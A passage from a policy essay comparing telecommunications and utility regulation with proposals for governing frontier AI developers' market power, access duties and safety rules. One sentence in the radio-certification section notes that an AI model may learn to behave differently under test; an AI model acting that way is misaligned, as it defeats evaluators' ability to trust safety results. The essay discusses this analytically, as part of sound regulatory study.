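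Universal service exists because a line to a remote farm may cost more than the farmer can pay. American carriers now pay roughly $8 billion a year into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. An API costs about the same to provide wherever the customer is, so the case for a similar subsidy in AI is weaker.

### Who bears the heavier duties

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 created three levels of interconnection duties, listed in govinfo's *§ 251. Interconnection*. Every carrier must connect with the others. Local telephone companies must also let customers keep their numbers and let other firms resell their service. The heaviest duties apply to incumbents, meaning the companies that already ran local service on 8 February 1996 and any later company that the FCC finds comparable. An incumbent must give rivals a connection as good as its own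 and rent them parts of its network. A carrier with less than 2% of the country's lines can ask its state regulator to suspend or change many of these duties.

The European Union decides when to regulate telecommunications operators by analysing markets rather than by setting a date. A national regulator defines a market, such as wholesale access to fixed lines, and asks whether barriers to entry are high and lasting, whether competition is likely to develop anyway, and whether ordinary competition law would be enough. If regulation seems justified, the regulator looks for an operator with significant market power, meaning one that can largely ignore its competitors and customers. It can then make that operator open its network, treat rivals as it treats its own divisions, or charge a regulated price. The regulator normally repeats the analysis within five years and lifts these duties if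 the operator no longer has significant market power.

Oxera's *Decoding the Digital Networks Act* (2026) describes this system as a core part of EU telecommunications law from the start. *The Digital Network Act proposal* (Genna, 2026) traces the structure of today's code to a 2002 framework that followed the opening of national markets in 1998. The code is a directive, which each member state had to write into its own law. In January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing it with a regulation that would apply directly (De Luca, *Digital networks act legislation*, 2026). The proposal would keep the market-power system, according to JD Supra's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for a Regulation for the Digital Networks Act*.

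For AI models, the analysis would probably begin with a long argument about how to define the market. If the market is paid API access, Menlo Ventures estimates Anthropic's share at 40%, below the 50% at which EU competition law usually presumes dominance. Counting open-weight models that people run themselves would lower that share further. A regulator could find that several companies hold power jointly, but that is harder to prove. The five-year timetable is also awkward, since ChatGPT is less than five years old.

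Even so, both systems base their heaviest duties on a company's position in its market. The AI laws use training compute and revenue, which say little about how many other businesses depend on the developer. Compute thresholds and audits are there to control danger, while most telecommunications duties control access and price. (Telecommunications law does have safety rules, for instance on emergency calls, and the EU proposal covers network security.)

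### Certifying a radio

Equipment certification is the exception, because it tests the product itself. eCFR's *§ 15.109 Radiated emission limits*, from the online code of American regulations, gives these limits for devices that emit radio energy as a by-product, such as home computers:

| Frequency (MHz) | Maximum field strength at 3 metres (microvolts per metre) |
|---|---|
| 30–88 | 100 |
| 88–216 | 150 |
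| 216–960 | 200 |
| Above 960 | 500 |

Engineers can convert a field strength E, measured at a distance d from a source that radiates equally in all directions, into radiated power:

P = (E × d)² ÷ 30

The strictest limit is a field strength of 0.0001 volts per metre, measured 3 metres from the device, so the device may radiate about three billionths of a watt. Two competent laboratories testing the same device should get nearly the same result.

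Manufacturers can test many such devices themselves and declare that they comply, but transmitters such as mobile phones generally need a certificate. The FCC's *Approval Guide* explains that the manufacturer registers with the commission and then applies to a Telecommunication Certification Body, submitting technical information about the product. NIST, the American standards institute, requires these bodies to be accredited under the international standard for testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025). It also reviews their compliance with the standard for organisations that certify products (ISO/IEC 17065).

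Telecommunications regulators can control interference by limiting a device's field strength, measured in microvolts per metre. Nobody has agreed on a comparable measure of an AI model's danger, so lawmakers have nothing to set a limit on. Accreditors also have no settled test method they could use to check whether a laboratory is competent. California is starting instead by recognising expert assessors and letting them choose what to measure.

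Radio tests are also harder to invalidate by accident than tests of AI models. A model may learn to behave differently under test without anybody intending it, whereas a radio manufacturer would have to deliberately build a device that behaves well only in the laboratory, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

Some parts of AI safety could still be certified this way. A laboratory could measure how long a developer takes to shut down every running copy of a model, or check whether the developer's records show everyone who has copied the weights. Regulators could set numerical limits for both now, though passing would prove only that the controls work, not that the model is safe.

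### The case for utility rules

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) want to apply to AI the law of networks, platforms and utilities, which includes common carriage. They divide the industry into layers, each dependent on those below it. Their market figures date mostly from 2021 to 2023.

| Layer | Who controls it | Rules they suggest |
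|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs 80–95% of the processors used for AI; TSMC makes them, with machines that only ASML supplies | Equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce; subsidies that help new firms |
| Cloud computing | Amazon has over 30%, Microsoft about 20%, with Google behind them | Separation from models and applications; equal access at published prices; a public alternative |
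| Models | A few companies that can afford the data and training | Equal access through APIs; a common API; perhaps models that their users own |
| Applications | Many companies, most of which rely on other firms' models | Mainly protection from companies in the lower layers |

They worry most about companies that operate in several layers. A cloud company with its own AI model can charge a rival developer more for computing than it charges itself, or copy a customer's successful product. Investors who expect this may not fund the rival. Switching suppliers is a limited remedy, because some businesses have said even a 20% discount wouldn't persuade them to change cloud provider.

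Narechania and Sitaraman think competition lawsuits will be too slow and too narrow. In 2009, for example, the Supreme Court heard a complaint from internet providers that rented lines from AT&T. The providers said they couldn't compete because AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own internet service cheaply. The court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell to them, and therefore no duty to offer terms that let them survive.

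Narechania and Sitaraman's strongest remedy is separation, which would stop cloud companies from owning AI models and applications. They would leave chips and cloud computing together for now, because combining them may have real benefits. The precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railways from carrying most goods they had an interest in, so that they couldn't favour their own freight. Separation is easier to enforce than an equal-treatment rule, because the regulator mostly needs to know who owns what. An equal-treatment rule would allow common ownership, but the regulator would have to compare prices, waiting times and technical support for thousands of customers.

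Separating cloud companies from AI developers would burden Google heavily, because it designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic count as ownership. As a side effect, separation would help safety regulators, because every developer that rented from a separate cloud company would have an independent supplier whose records could confirm its training compute.

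A public option, in which the government runs its own computing service alongside the private ones, would be gentler. It would limit what private providers could charge and give researchers an alternative. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the planned National AI Research Resource could fail to do this if it mostly buys computing from the same three companies.

### Objections to treating AI as a utility

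Utility rules suit a monopoly best, but several companies make frontier models. Sitaraman accepts in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the model layer is more competitive than chips or cloud computing. Falling prices also suggest competition. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $1.25 for the much more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. These figures slightly overstate the savings, because reasoning models use more tokens on each answer, but traditional monopolies rarely cut prices this much.

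Falling prices are a good argument against price controls but a weaker one against equal-treatment rules, since a start-up's bill can fall every year and still be higher than what the supplier charges its own competing product. Cheap alternatives haven't won over most customers either. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech finding that closed models took about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open ones were often cheaper and increasingly comparable. The paper attributes this to the cost of switching, and says that hundreds of applications faced expensive changes when OpenAI altered how they connected to GPT-3.5. Some customers may also prefer closed models because they have usually been better.

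The technology may also be too unstable for lasting rules. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the products change quickly but the structure of the industry doesn't, and that a government that waits will face companies with more political power to resist regulation. Their argument is convincing for chips and for cloud computing, where the same three companies still had about two-thirds of the world's capacity in January 2026, according to the same Brookings article. It is less convincing for models, because developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have come close to the leaders with much less computing power.

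The most serious objection is that utility regulation has often protected incumbents. MCI asked the FCC in 1963 for permission to run a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis, but AT&T objected and MCI did not get approval until 1969. American airline regulators admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978. In both industries newcomers needed the government's permission to enter, which licensing requires but an equal-treatment rule does not. An interconnection duty makes entry easier because the incumbent has to help newcomers.

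Access duties can still reduce investment. The Supreme Court warned in 2004 that forcing a company to share its facilities may discourage both the company and its rivals from building more. This risk matters for AI, which depends on huge spending on data centres. Narechania and Sitaraman would impose duties in advance only where the likely benefits outweigh the harms, including the risk of new barriers to entry.

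### What followed the 1996 Act

In a piece published by Brookings, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, draws lessons for AI from the opening of communications markets to competition. Telephone, cable and broadcasting companies had operated under separate rules. Once digital networks could carry all three services, Congress let the companies into each other's markets and told the FCC to deal with anyone who controlled a bottleneck. Wheeler concludes that "scale won" despite the more than 100 actions the commission took to carry this out.

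The breakup of the old AT&T in 1984 created seven regional telephone companies. By the end of 2006, mergers had reduced them to three. The largest had absorbed three of the others, bought its former parent and taken the AT&T name. Consolidation was even clearer in radio. Before the Telecommunications Act of 1996, one company could own at most 40 stations nationwide. The Act removed that limit, and by 2002 Clear Channel owned more than 1,200.

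Access rules can't do much to protect competition if the companies that have to share their networks are free to buy each other. The telecommunications rules also took nine years to settle. In 1996 Congress gave the FCC six months to write them, and it met the deadline. But the Supreme Court rejected its list of the network parts that incumbents had to rent out, the appeals court found fault with later versions, and the FCC didn't produce a list that held up in court until 2005. If an AI access rule took that long, the models it covered would no longer be in use.

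Wheeler expects AI companies to behave as the telephone companies did. When competition made long-distance calls cheap, AT&T moved into local service, and local companies began selling bundles that were hard to leave. He sees early signs that AI models are also becoming interchangeable, which would push developers into selling applications in competition with their own customers. He proposes guaranteeing fair access to computing power, models and distribution first, and dealing with safety, civil rights and consumer protection afterwards.

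He goes too far in saying that the second step is impossible without the first, on the grounds that nobody can audit a system they can't see. An auditor needs access to the model, but it doesn't follow that every customer does. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview without any general right of access to it, and the EU can demand information from a developer that has no obligations to its rivals.

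### When the duty to serve meets a dangerous function

Wheeler would make access "subject to national security and safety protections", but does not say how this would work. In a hypothetical case, a developer sells its model to everyone but limits the most advanced hacking functions to 20 partners. It also sells its own security scanner, which uses those functions. A small company that protects hospitals asks for the same access, and the developer refuses on safety grounds.

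Common carriage never required carriers to serve literally everyone, so a similar duty would not force the developer to accept a criminal's front company along with the hospital company. Under the American statute, a regulator would ask whether the hospital company's request is reasonable, whether it wants a "like" service to the one the partners get, and whether there is a good reason to treat it differently. The developer could easily justify refusing an anonymous buyer, but it would struggle to justify refusing a company with the same qualifications as its partners, particularly if the refusal protects its own scanner.

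The number of customers matters too, even if all of them are honest. If each has a probability p of leaking the functions to a criminal in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n customers is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk from each customer were an illustrative 1%, the chance of the event happening at least once would be 18% with 20 customers, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. A developer could therefore have an honest reason to stop at 20, and a regulator that only asked whether each applicant was trustworthy would miss that reason.

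The history of telephone regulation offers a way to separate real safety reasons from excuses. AT&T used to forbid customers from attaching other companies' equipment, on the ground that it might damage the network. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban in a case about a device that linked two-way radios to telephone lines. AT&T then required customers to use a protective connector that it supplied. In 1975 the FCC adopted rules to replace the connector requirement with a registration scheme. Under the scheme, anyone's equipment could connect if it met published standards for protecting the network, so AT&T no longer decided which equipment was safe.

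The 1996 Act also puts the burden of proof on the incumbent when rivals want to install equipment in its buildings. The incumbent must let them unless it can show the state regulator that this isn't practical, for technical reasons or for lack of space.

An AI rule could combine these ideas:

1. A safety agency approves a narrow definition of the restricted functions, so that the developer can't hold back ordinary programming tools as well.
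2. The developer publishes the qualifications for access, such as identity checks, secure systems and a record of defensive work.
3. Its own product teams must meet the same conditions as outsiders.
4. It answers each application within a fixed time and gives reasons. If the applicant appeals, the developer has to prove that the refusal was necessary.
5. The restriction expires after six months unless the agency renews it.

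Narechania and Sitaraman mention a version of the second idea, in which cloud or model users would need a licence that shows they have suitable training. They concede that such screening could raise barriers to entry, so the qualifications shouldn't require more staff or money than are needed for safety.

If 60 companies qualify and the agency thinks only 20 can safely have access, the developer shouldn't fill the places with its best customers. The agency could give priority to the companies that protect the most people, and treat the developer's own scanner team as one of the applicants. A competition authority could check that everyone followed the rules, but it shouldn't be able to raise the limit. The agency can admit more companies later if the limit is too low, but nobody can take back leaked functions.

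## Whether advanced AI is an industry that holds power over others

The case for imposing duties modelled on telephone law on frontier AI developers depends on how badly others need a developer and how easily they could leave it. Telephone customers usually had only one line into the house. If a business could replace its AI supplier in an afternoon, such duties would achieve very little.

An industry holds power over others when its firms control something others cannot readily do without, and so can set terms for them. Size alone isn't enough, since a huge supermarket chain can still lose a customer to the shop across the road. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* gives the example of American railways. The federal government, which had lent the railways money, obtained special low rates for its own freight and passengers, while farmers in towns with a single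 line paid as much as the market would bear. The railways had much more power over those farmers than over the government.

For prices, some arithmetic makes "readily" more precise. Suppose a rival charges r a month, switching costs S once, and the customer plans T months ahead. The current supplier can charge up to:

r + S ÷ T

In a hypothetical case, a rival charges $40,000 a month, rewriting and retesting the software to switch costs $240,000, and the customer plans a year ahead. The current supplier can charge up to $60,000 a month before the customer would save money by leaving. The extra $20,000 a month measures the supplier's power over the price. A shared format for sending requests to models that halved the cost of switching would reduce the extra to $10,000 a month.

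### Five kinds of power

A firm can have power over more than prices. It has power over access if it can refuse, delay or limit something people need. It has power over information if it decides what people find out, or knows a great deal about them. It has power over governments when officials need its products, money or expertise badly enough to adjust policy to suit it. It has power over physical security if it controls the means to attack or protect people and infrastructure.

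The ratings below are rough judgements.

| | Prices | Access | Information | Governments | Physical security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Some, over firms that can't borrow elsewhere | Strong; it can refuse a loan or close an account | Sees its customers' finances | Strong in a crisis, if its failure would spread | Little |
| Telephone network | Strong where there is one line | Strong | Knows who calls whom, but rarely chooses what they hear | Some | Some, through emergency calls |
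| Newspaper | Little | Little | Strong | Some, through voters | Little |
| Arms maker | Strong once a government needs its spare parts | Strong for the same reason | Little | Strong, but the government is also its main customer | Strong |
| Frontier AI developer | Weak for ordinary work | Strong for the newest abilities, for a few months | Possibly strong | Growing | Growing, through hacking and defence |

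A newspaper has influence, but it mostly doesn't meet the definition, because few people depend on it and its readers can buy another paper. Democracies have usually been reluctant to license newspapers because licensing would give officials power over the press. For decades, American regulators instead barred a company from owning both a daily newspaper and a broadcaster in the same market.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) similarly lists economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and divides it among people, the state, companies and AI systems. It treats AI as a separate holder of power because organisations rebuild their procedures around a system and then can't easily remove it, but it does not claim that AI is a person.

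The map by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues is useful because it shows power moving in several directions. In one of their examples, a British welfare department's fraud-detection system wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. The software gave the state more power over its citizens, and no frontier developer was involved. However, counting AI as a holder of power is confusing when deciding whom to regulate. They point out that a failed system cannot explain itself or promise to reform. A legal duty has to fall on the company that controls the system or the organisation that relies on it.

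### The argument and the people who make it

The case for regulating AI developers as holders of power has three premises:

1. Firms that control what others cannot readily do without hold power over them.
2. Such power calls for public duties beyond product safety.
3. AI developers hold it, or soon will.

The premise about dependence is close to a definition. People mostly disagree about whether developers have this power and what a government should do about it.

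The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* that they are. She draws on the history of large American companies in the late nineteenth century. Politicians first asked whether size was a problem only in "bad" companies, but nobody could define "bad" well enough. The aim then became to ensure that a democracy could regulate the companies it was responsible for. On this view, a company can reach what Bryson calls "the wrong scale of power" without doing anything wrong.

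Bryson thinks the only really new feature of today's companies is their reach across borders. Railways and electricity networks could also have crossed borders, but governments kept them national. She proposes a treaty organisation that countries could join or leave quickly. Companies would pay each region for the infrastructure, education and data they use, and get stable laws and costs in return. She suggests that decisions require the agreement of governments representing 70% of the population covered, so that no one country can block them.

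Bryson admits that the plan is ambitious. It is also awkward, because she wants to rule out regulatory capture but expects the companies to help shape the rules.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on international law, argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private actors, not between East and West or North and South. Machine learning began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The essay compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. It acknowledges that today's companies have far less economic and military power, but says their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

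*The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2026) reports that Sam Altman expects people to buy metered intelligence as they buy electricity, at a price that approaches the cost of the electricity used to produce it. That would make AI as necessary as a utility, but a company that sells at close to cost isn't using much power over prices. Altman's forecast therefore supports only part of the argument that AI holds power over other industries.

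### Seven weeks at the top

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, make the fullest case that AI companies have little market power. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply a market more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a quantity, and two firms would divide the total into Q₁ and Q₂:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

AI looks like a natural monopoly because training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap, but Goldstein and Salib argue that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and answering users costs around $5 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. These numbers are rough, and the training figure is speculative. Frontier companies also still lose money because they spend so much on research and growth. Even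 so, a market of that size has room for several firms that each spend $1 billion on training.

Catching up is also cheaper than leading. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training to a given level halves every eight months. A $1 billion model would therefore cost $125 million to match after two years. Scaling laws help followers too. If a model's prediction error falls with the 0.05 power of compute, about what an early OpenAI study found, a tenth of the compute raises the error by only about 12%. (That could still be the difference between completing a network attack and failing.)

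Goldstein and Salib think network effects now matter less for AI companies than once seemed likely. More users can give a company more training data, but developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in virtual environments their own engineers build. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though Google in 2017 had the money, the computing power and the transformer design it had just invented.

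The lead among AI models changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that the top position on Epoch's Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median model held that position for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

That median is for individual models, and a company can replace its own leading model with a better one. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI rose from 154.7 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 161.3 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, with two other record-setting models in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 came out in the same months and scored slightly below OpenAI's best at the time. Claude Fable 5 reached 161.0 in June. These differences are well within the margins of error, so the exact order means little. But OpenAI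 seems to have stayed at or near the top for about six months as its models replaced one another.

Competition also comes from outside the leading three. Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 in April. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7 in June, about the same as Google's best model seven months earlier.

Prices have also kept falling. Goldstein and Salib point out that GPT-5 cost an eighth as much per input token as OpenAI's less capable o3, which was released less than four months earlier, according to Epoch. For ordinary work, customers therefore have good alternatives, and no developer has much power over prices. A developer can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its newest model can do and cheaper models can't, and those tasks keep changing.

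### What the rankings leave out

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. Those are the parts of the industry where Narechania and Sitaraman found the most concentration, and where companies are spending the most money. Policy Circle's *US Big Tech’s AI race is becoming a race for monopoly* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, made $44.9 billion in capital investments in one quarter of 2026. Meta planned to spend $130–145 billion for the year, and Amazon about $220 billion.

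A new developer can rent computing power instead of matching this spending, but it will probably rent from one of the companies doing the spending, which may also sell a competing model. A business that switches AI models may still end up paying the same cloud company.

Large technology companies also own stakes in AI developers. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma (2026) argues that these crossholdings distort competition and could let one company's failure spread to the others. Goldstein and Salib reply that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to its investors outright, and that OpenAI and Microsoft quarrel as often as they cooperate. A minority investor can still have influence, especially if it also supplies the developer's computing power.

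Revenue is weaker evidence of dependence, because it shows that customers want the product but not that they would struggle to leave. Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, says Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $4 billion in mid-2025 to $19 billion by early 2026. Where the models are used matters more. Moini lists operating systems, browsers, medical records and programming tools, and expects that on current trends nearly every company that uses electricity will also use a frontier model.

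A hospital may not know which AI model its records software uses. If the software company can switch models without the hospital noticing, the hospital depends on the software company and not on the AI developer. If the software works properly with only one model, both the hospital and the software company depend on that model's developer.

Developers have clearer power over who can use their strongest models. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. Software companies outside the programme had to wait while rivals inside it could make their products safer, although everyone who uses the repaired software benefits. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos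 Preview, though the timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused the increase.

Unreleased models barely appear in this evidence. Epoch's table lists one of Google DeepMind's research systems as unreleased and gives it no score. The OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was also unreleased. If a developer used its best model for six months before selling it, its customers would be competing with a company whose tools they couldn't buy. A ranking of released models would not show this.

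Power over governments is harder to measure. Daily Maverick columnist Steven Boykey Sidley puts the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion, about the size of India's economy. The comparison makes the companies look bigger than they are, because a company's value reflects many years of expected profits, while an economy's size is one year's output. The total also includes SpaceX's rocket business.

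The events of 2026 suggest that the US government and AI companies have power over each other, much as a government and its arms makers do. The White House left three companies to agree on safety standards among themselves, partly because they know more about the subject than it does. But earlier in the year it had forced one of them to switch off its best models within days. Foreign governments are in a weaker position, since they had no part in the Washington decision that cut off their citizens' access to Anthropic's models.

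Developers already have some power over access and security, but very little over the price of ordinary work. More competition wouldn't necessarily reduce their power. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have no monopoly power, earn very thin profit margins and even reduce inequality, but "nonetheless are immensely powerful".

### Can rules about uses deal with power?

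Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject licensing, would put most safety rules on how people use AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for phishing (tricking someone into revealing a password). Restricting the model would block honest users too, so email filters and safer browsers are better defences. For biology, they would focus on screening people who order dangerous materials.

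This is a good objection to relying on model-level safety rules to stop misuse, but it doesn't address developers' power over others. A lending law can govern how a bank uses a model, and a medical law can govern how a hospital uses one. Neither stops the developer from cutting off the bank's access or giving the hospital's supplier worse terms than its own product gets.

Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology, and it is one of their reasons for opposing licensing. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes or job losses.

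In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about jobs over the next decade, but rejects the label "normal" and thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. If so, it matters even more who controls AI, but that doesn't settle which duties a legislature should impose.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licence justified by fear of superintelligence is open to this objection, because many reasonable people don't share the fear. A duty to treat customers equally can be justified by facts that people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can still agree on, such as how many customers a company has and how hard it is for them to leave.

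Goldstein and Salib object for a different reason. They would not intervene for now, even if a developer gained some market power. They compare that power to a patent, which gives an inventor a temporary monopoly because the expected profit pays for the research. They consider controls on price and quality especially harmful.

The patent comparison is most convincing against price controls. It is less convincing against rules that require a developer to treat similar customers alike, because the developer can still charge them all a high price and recover what it spent on research. It is also less convincing when a developer profits by favouring its own product, because that profit comes partly from holding back other people's inventions.

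### When regulation protects the powerful

A regulator may end up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The Civitas Institute, which is sceptical of heavy AI regulation, cites Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company. State and federal regulators mostly failed to encourage competition, and some of their interventions entrenched the company. The public got a real alternative only when a new communications technology arrived.

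The same history also shows that waiting can do harm. During Western Union's decades of dominance, millions of Americans couldn't afford to send a telegram. AI customers may get an alternative sooner because models improve so quickly, but the cloud companies' position has changed much less.

Rules can also outlast the power they were meant to control. According to an economics textbook that Goldstein and Salib quote, regulation often remains after a natural monopoly has disappeared. An end date would help if officials had to show that customers still lack alternatives before renewing the rule.

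Simple rules give companies less to lobby over, which favours separation over an equal-treatment rule. Under an equal-treatment rule, officials would have to keep deciding what counts as equal, and the companies will have more experts than the officials. *Silicon Sovereigns* says corporate lawyers have left government lawyers "hopelessly outgunned" when states tried to apply existing competition and copyright law to technology companies.

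### Power in the government's hands

Taking power away from a company may give it to the government. Kapoor and Narayanan develop this concern in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it targets harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

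They argue that keeping dangerous abilities away from the public would require controls on both open-weight models and API access. A licensing regime could grow into lasting government control over what AI research people may share and what products they may sell. They see the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk as an early example of such control.

Their historical example is encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that officials should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations eventually removed most of these restrictions, and online banking came to depend on the technology, but a restriction can do a lot of damage before it is lifted.

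Kapoor and Narayanan direct this objection at rules that stop people from releasing or using models. By their three tests, many duties meant to limit companies' power are fairly ordinary. For example, a law requiring a dominant company to treat customers equally responds to dominance that already exists, restricts the company that holds it, and can go through a legislature in the usual way. The same duty would be more extraordinary if a president imposed it by emergency order, or if officials could decide which companies were dominant without published criteria.

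Public ownership, by contrast, moves power to the state instead of limiting it. Daily Maverick describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time 50% tax on certain AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, take board seats and pay dividends to citizens. In June President Trump also suggested government stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Public ownership is attractive because the public paid for much of the early research and may bear much of the disruption.

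A government that owns part of a company also has a reason to regulate it lightly. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and a new safety rule would cut its value by 5%. A 10% public stake would lose $5 billion on paper, and a 50% stake would lose $25 billion. Officials could also be tempted to use the company's models against their opponents, particularly if they controlled board seats.

Amodei, Kapoor and Narayanan all worry about governments misusing control over AI, though they disagree about much else. This worry doesn't mean that private power should be left alone. A rule that forbids a company from favouring its own products gives officials much less power to misuse than a right to approve each of the company's models or appoint its directors. Courts can review how officials apply the rule. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues similarly want people, states and companies to check each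 other so that none dominates.

### A company that passes every audit

A hypothetical developer has models running inside the records software of most hospitals in a country. The models refuse dangerous requests, the weights are secure, and every test and incident report is in order.

When contracts come up for renewal, the company raises its prices because the hospitals would need a year to switch. It adds each new model to its own records software three months before rival software companies get access. It keeps its best model for its own staff, who use it to design products that compete with its customers' products. The founder controls most of the votes and could order staff to make the models favour a political party.

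A safety audit of the kind in current American laws and bills would probably find nothing wrong, because it checks the company against a framework for catastrophic risk. Other tools would address these problems, but few of them would do much to prevent accidents.

| Tool | Effect on power | Effect on accidents and misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Separating cloud, model and application companies | Removes the reason to favour a company's own products | Little |
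| Non-discrimination | Stops unequal prices and delays for similar customers | None; could spread dangerous functions without a safety exception |
| Limits on ownership | Stops one investor from influencing several rivals | Little |
| Internal checks on executives | Make it harder for one person to turn the models to private ends | Some; the same checks can stop a rushed release |
| Disclosure of internal use | Shows how far ahead the company's private models are | Some; gives warning of dangers before release |
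| Capability tests | Little | Find known kinds of dangerous ability |
| Security for model weights | May increase it, by keeping rivals out | Prevents theft |
| Incident reports and safety audits | Little, unless they also cover how the company uses its position | Reveal failures and broken promises |

Separation would bar the developer from owning the records software. Non-discrimination would let it keep the software but require it to offer rivals the new model on the same day. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, supported a narrower rule in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill aimed at large platforms that favour their own products. None of these rules would stop the prices hospitals pay from rising. To limit those increases, making it cheaper for hospitals to switch suppliers is probably better than a price cap, because it also encourages new suppliers.

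A company would need to disclose more about its internal use of models than California's act requires in its risk summaries. A customer or competition authority would want to know how long the company had used a better model than the one it sold, and in which markets. Some details could stay confidential. Financial disclosures to investors wouldn't be enough, because a model can give a company a large advantage over its customers without creating a risk that investors need to know about.

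Internal checks would have to cover the founder as well as the models. The company could require two senior people from different departments to approve any change to how its models discuss politics. It could also keep a record that executives can't alter, and protect staff who report misuse. The board committee in the White House accord oversees controls on what the models can do and how they behave, but it would do little about the orders of a founder who could replace its members.

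Measures that limit AI developers' power can also make misuse easier. In *LLMs should be common carriers* (2026), the blogger vrypan argues that customers who pay for a model's answers should be free to use them for any lawful purpose, including training a competing model. On this view, a telephone company could charge for calls but could not forbid customers from using the line to build a rival service. Prices would probably rise at first, vrypan accepts, because developers could no longer subsidize them and recover the money by keeping customers.

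A right to distil would make it much easier for followers to catch up, which would support the competition that Goldstein and Salib describe. It could also help someone copy a dangerous skill into a small open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. A legislature could allow distillation in general but exclude the hacking and biological functions that a safety agency had restricted. The developer would still need to monitor large customers to enforce the exclusion, and could learn a good deal about its future competitors by doing so.
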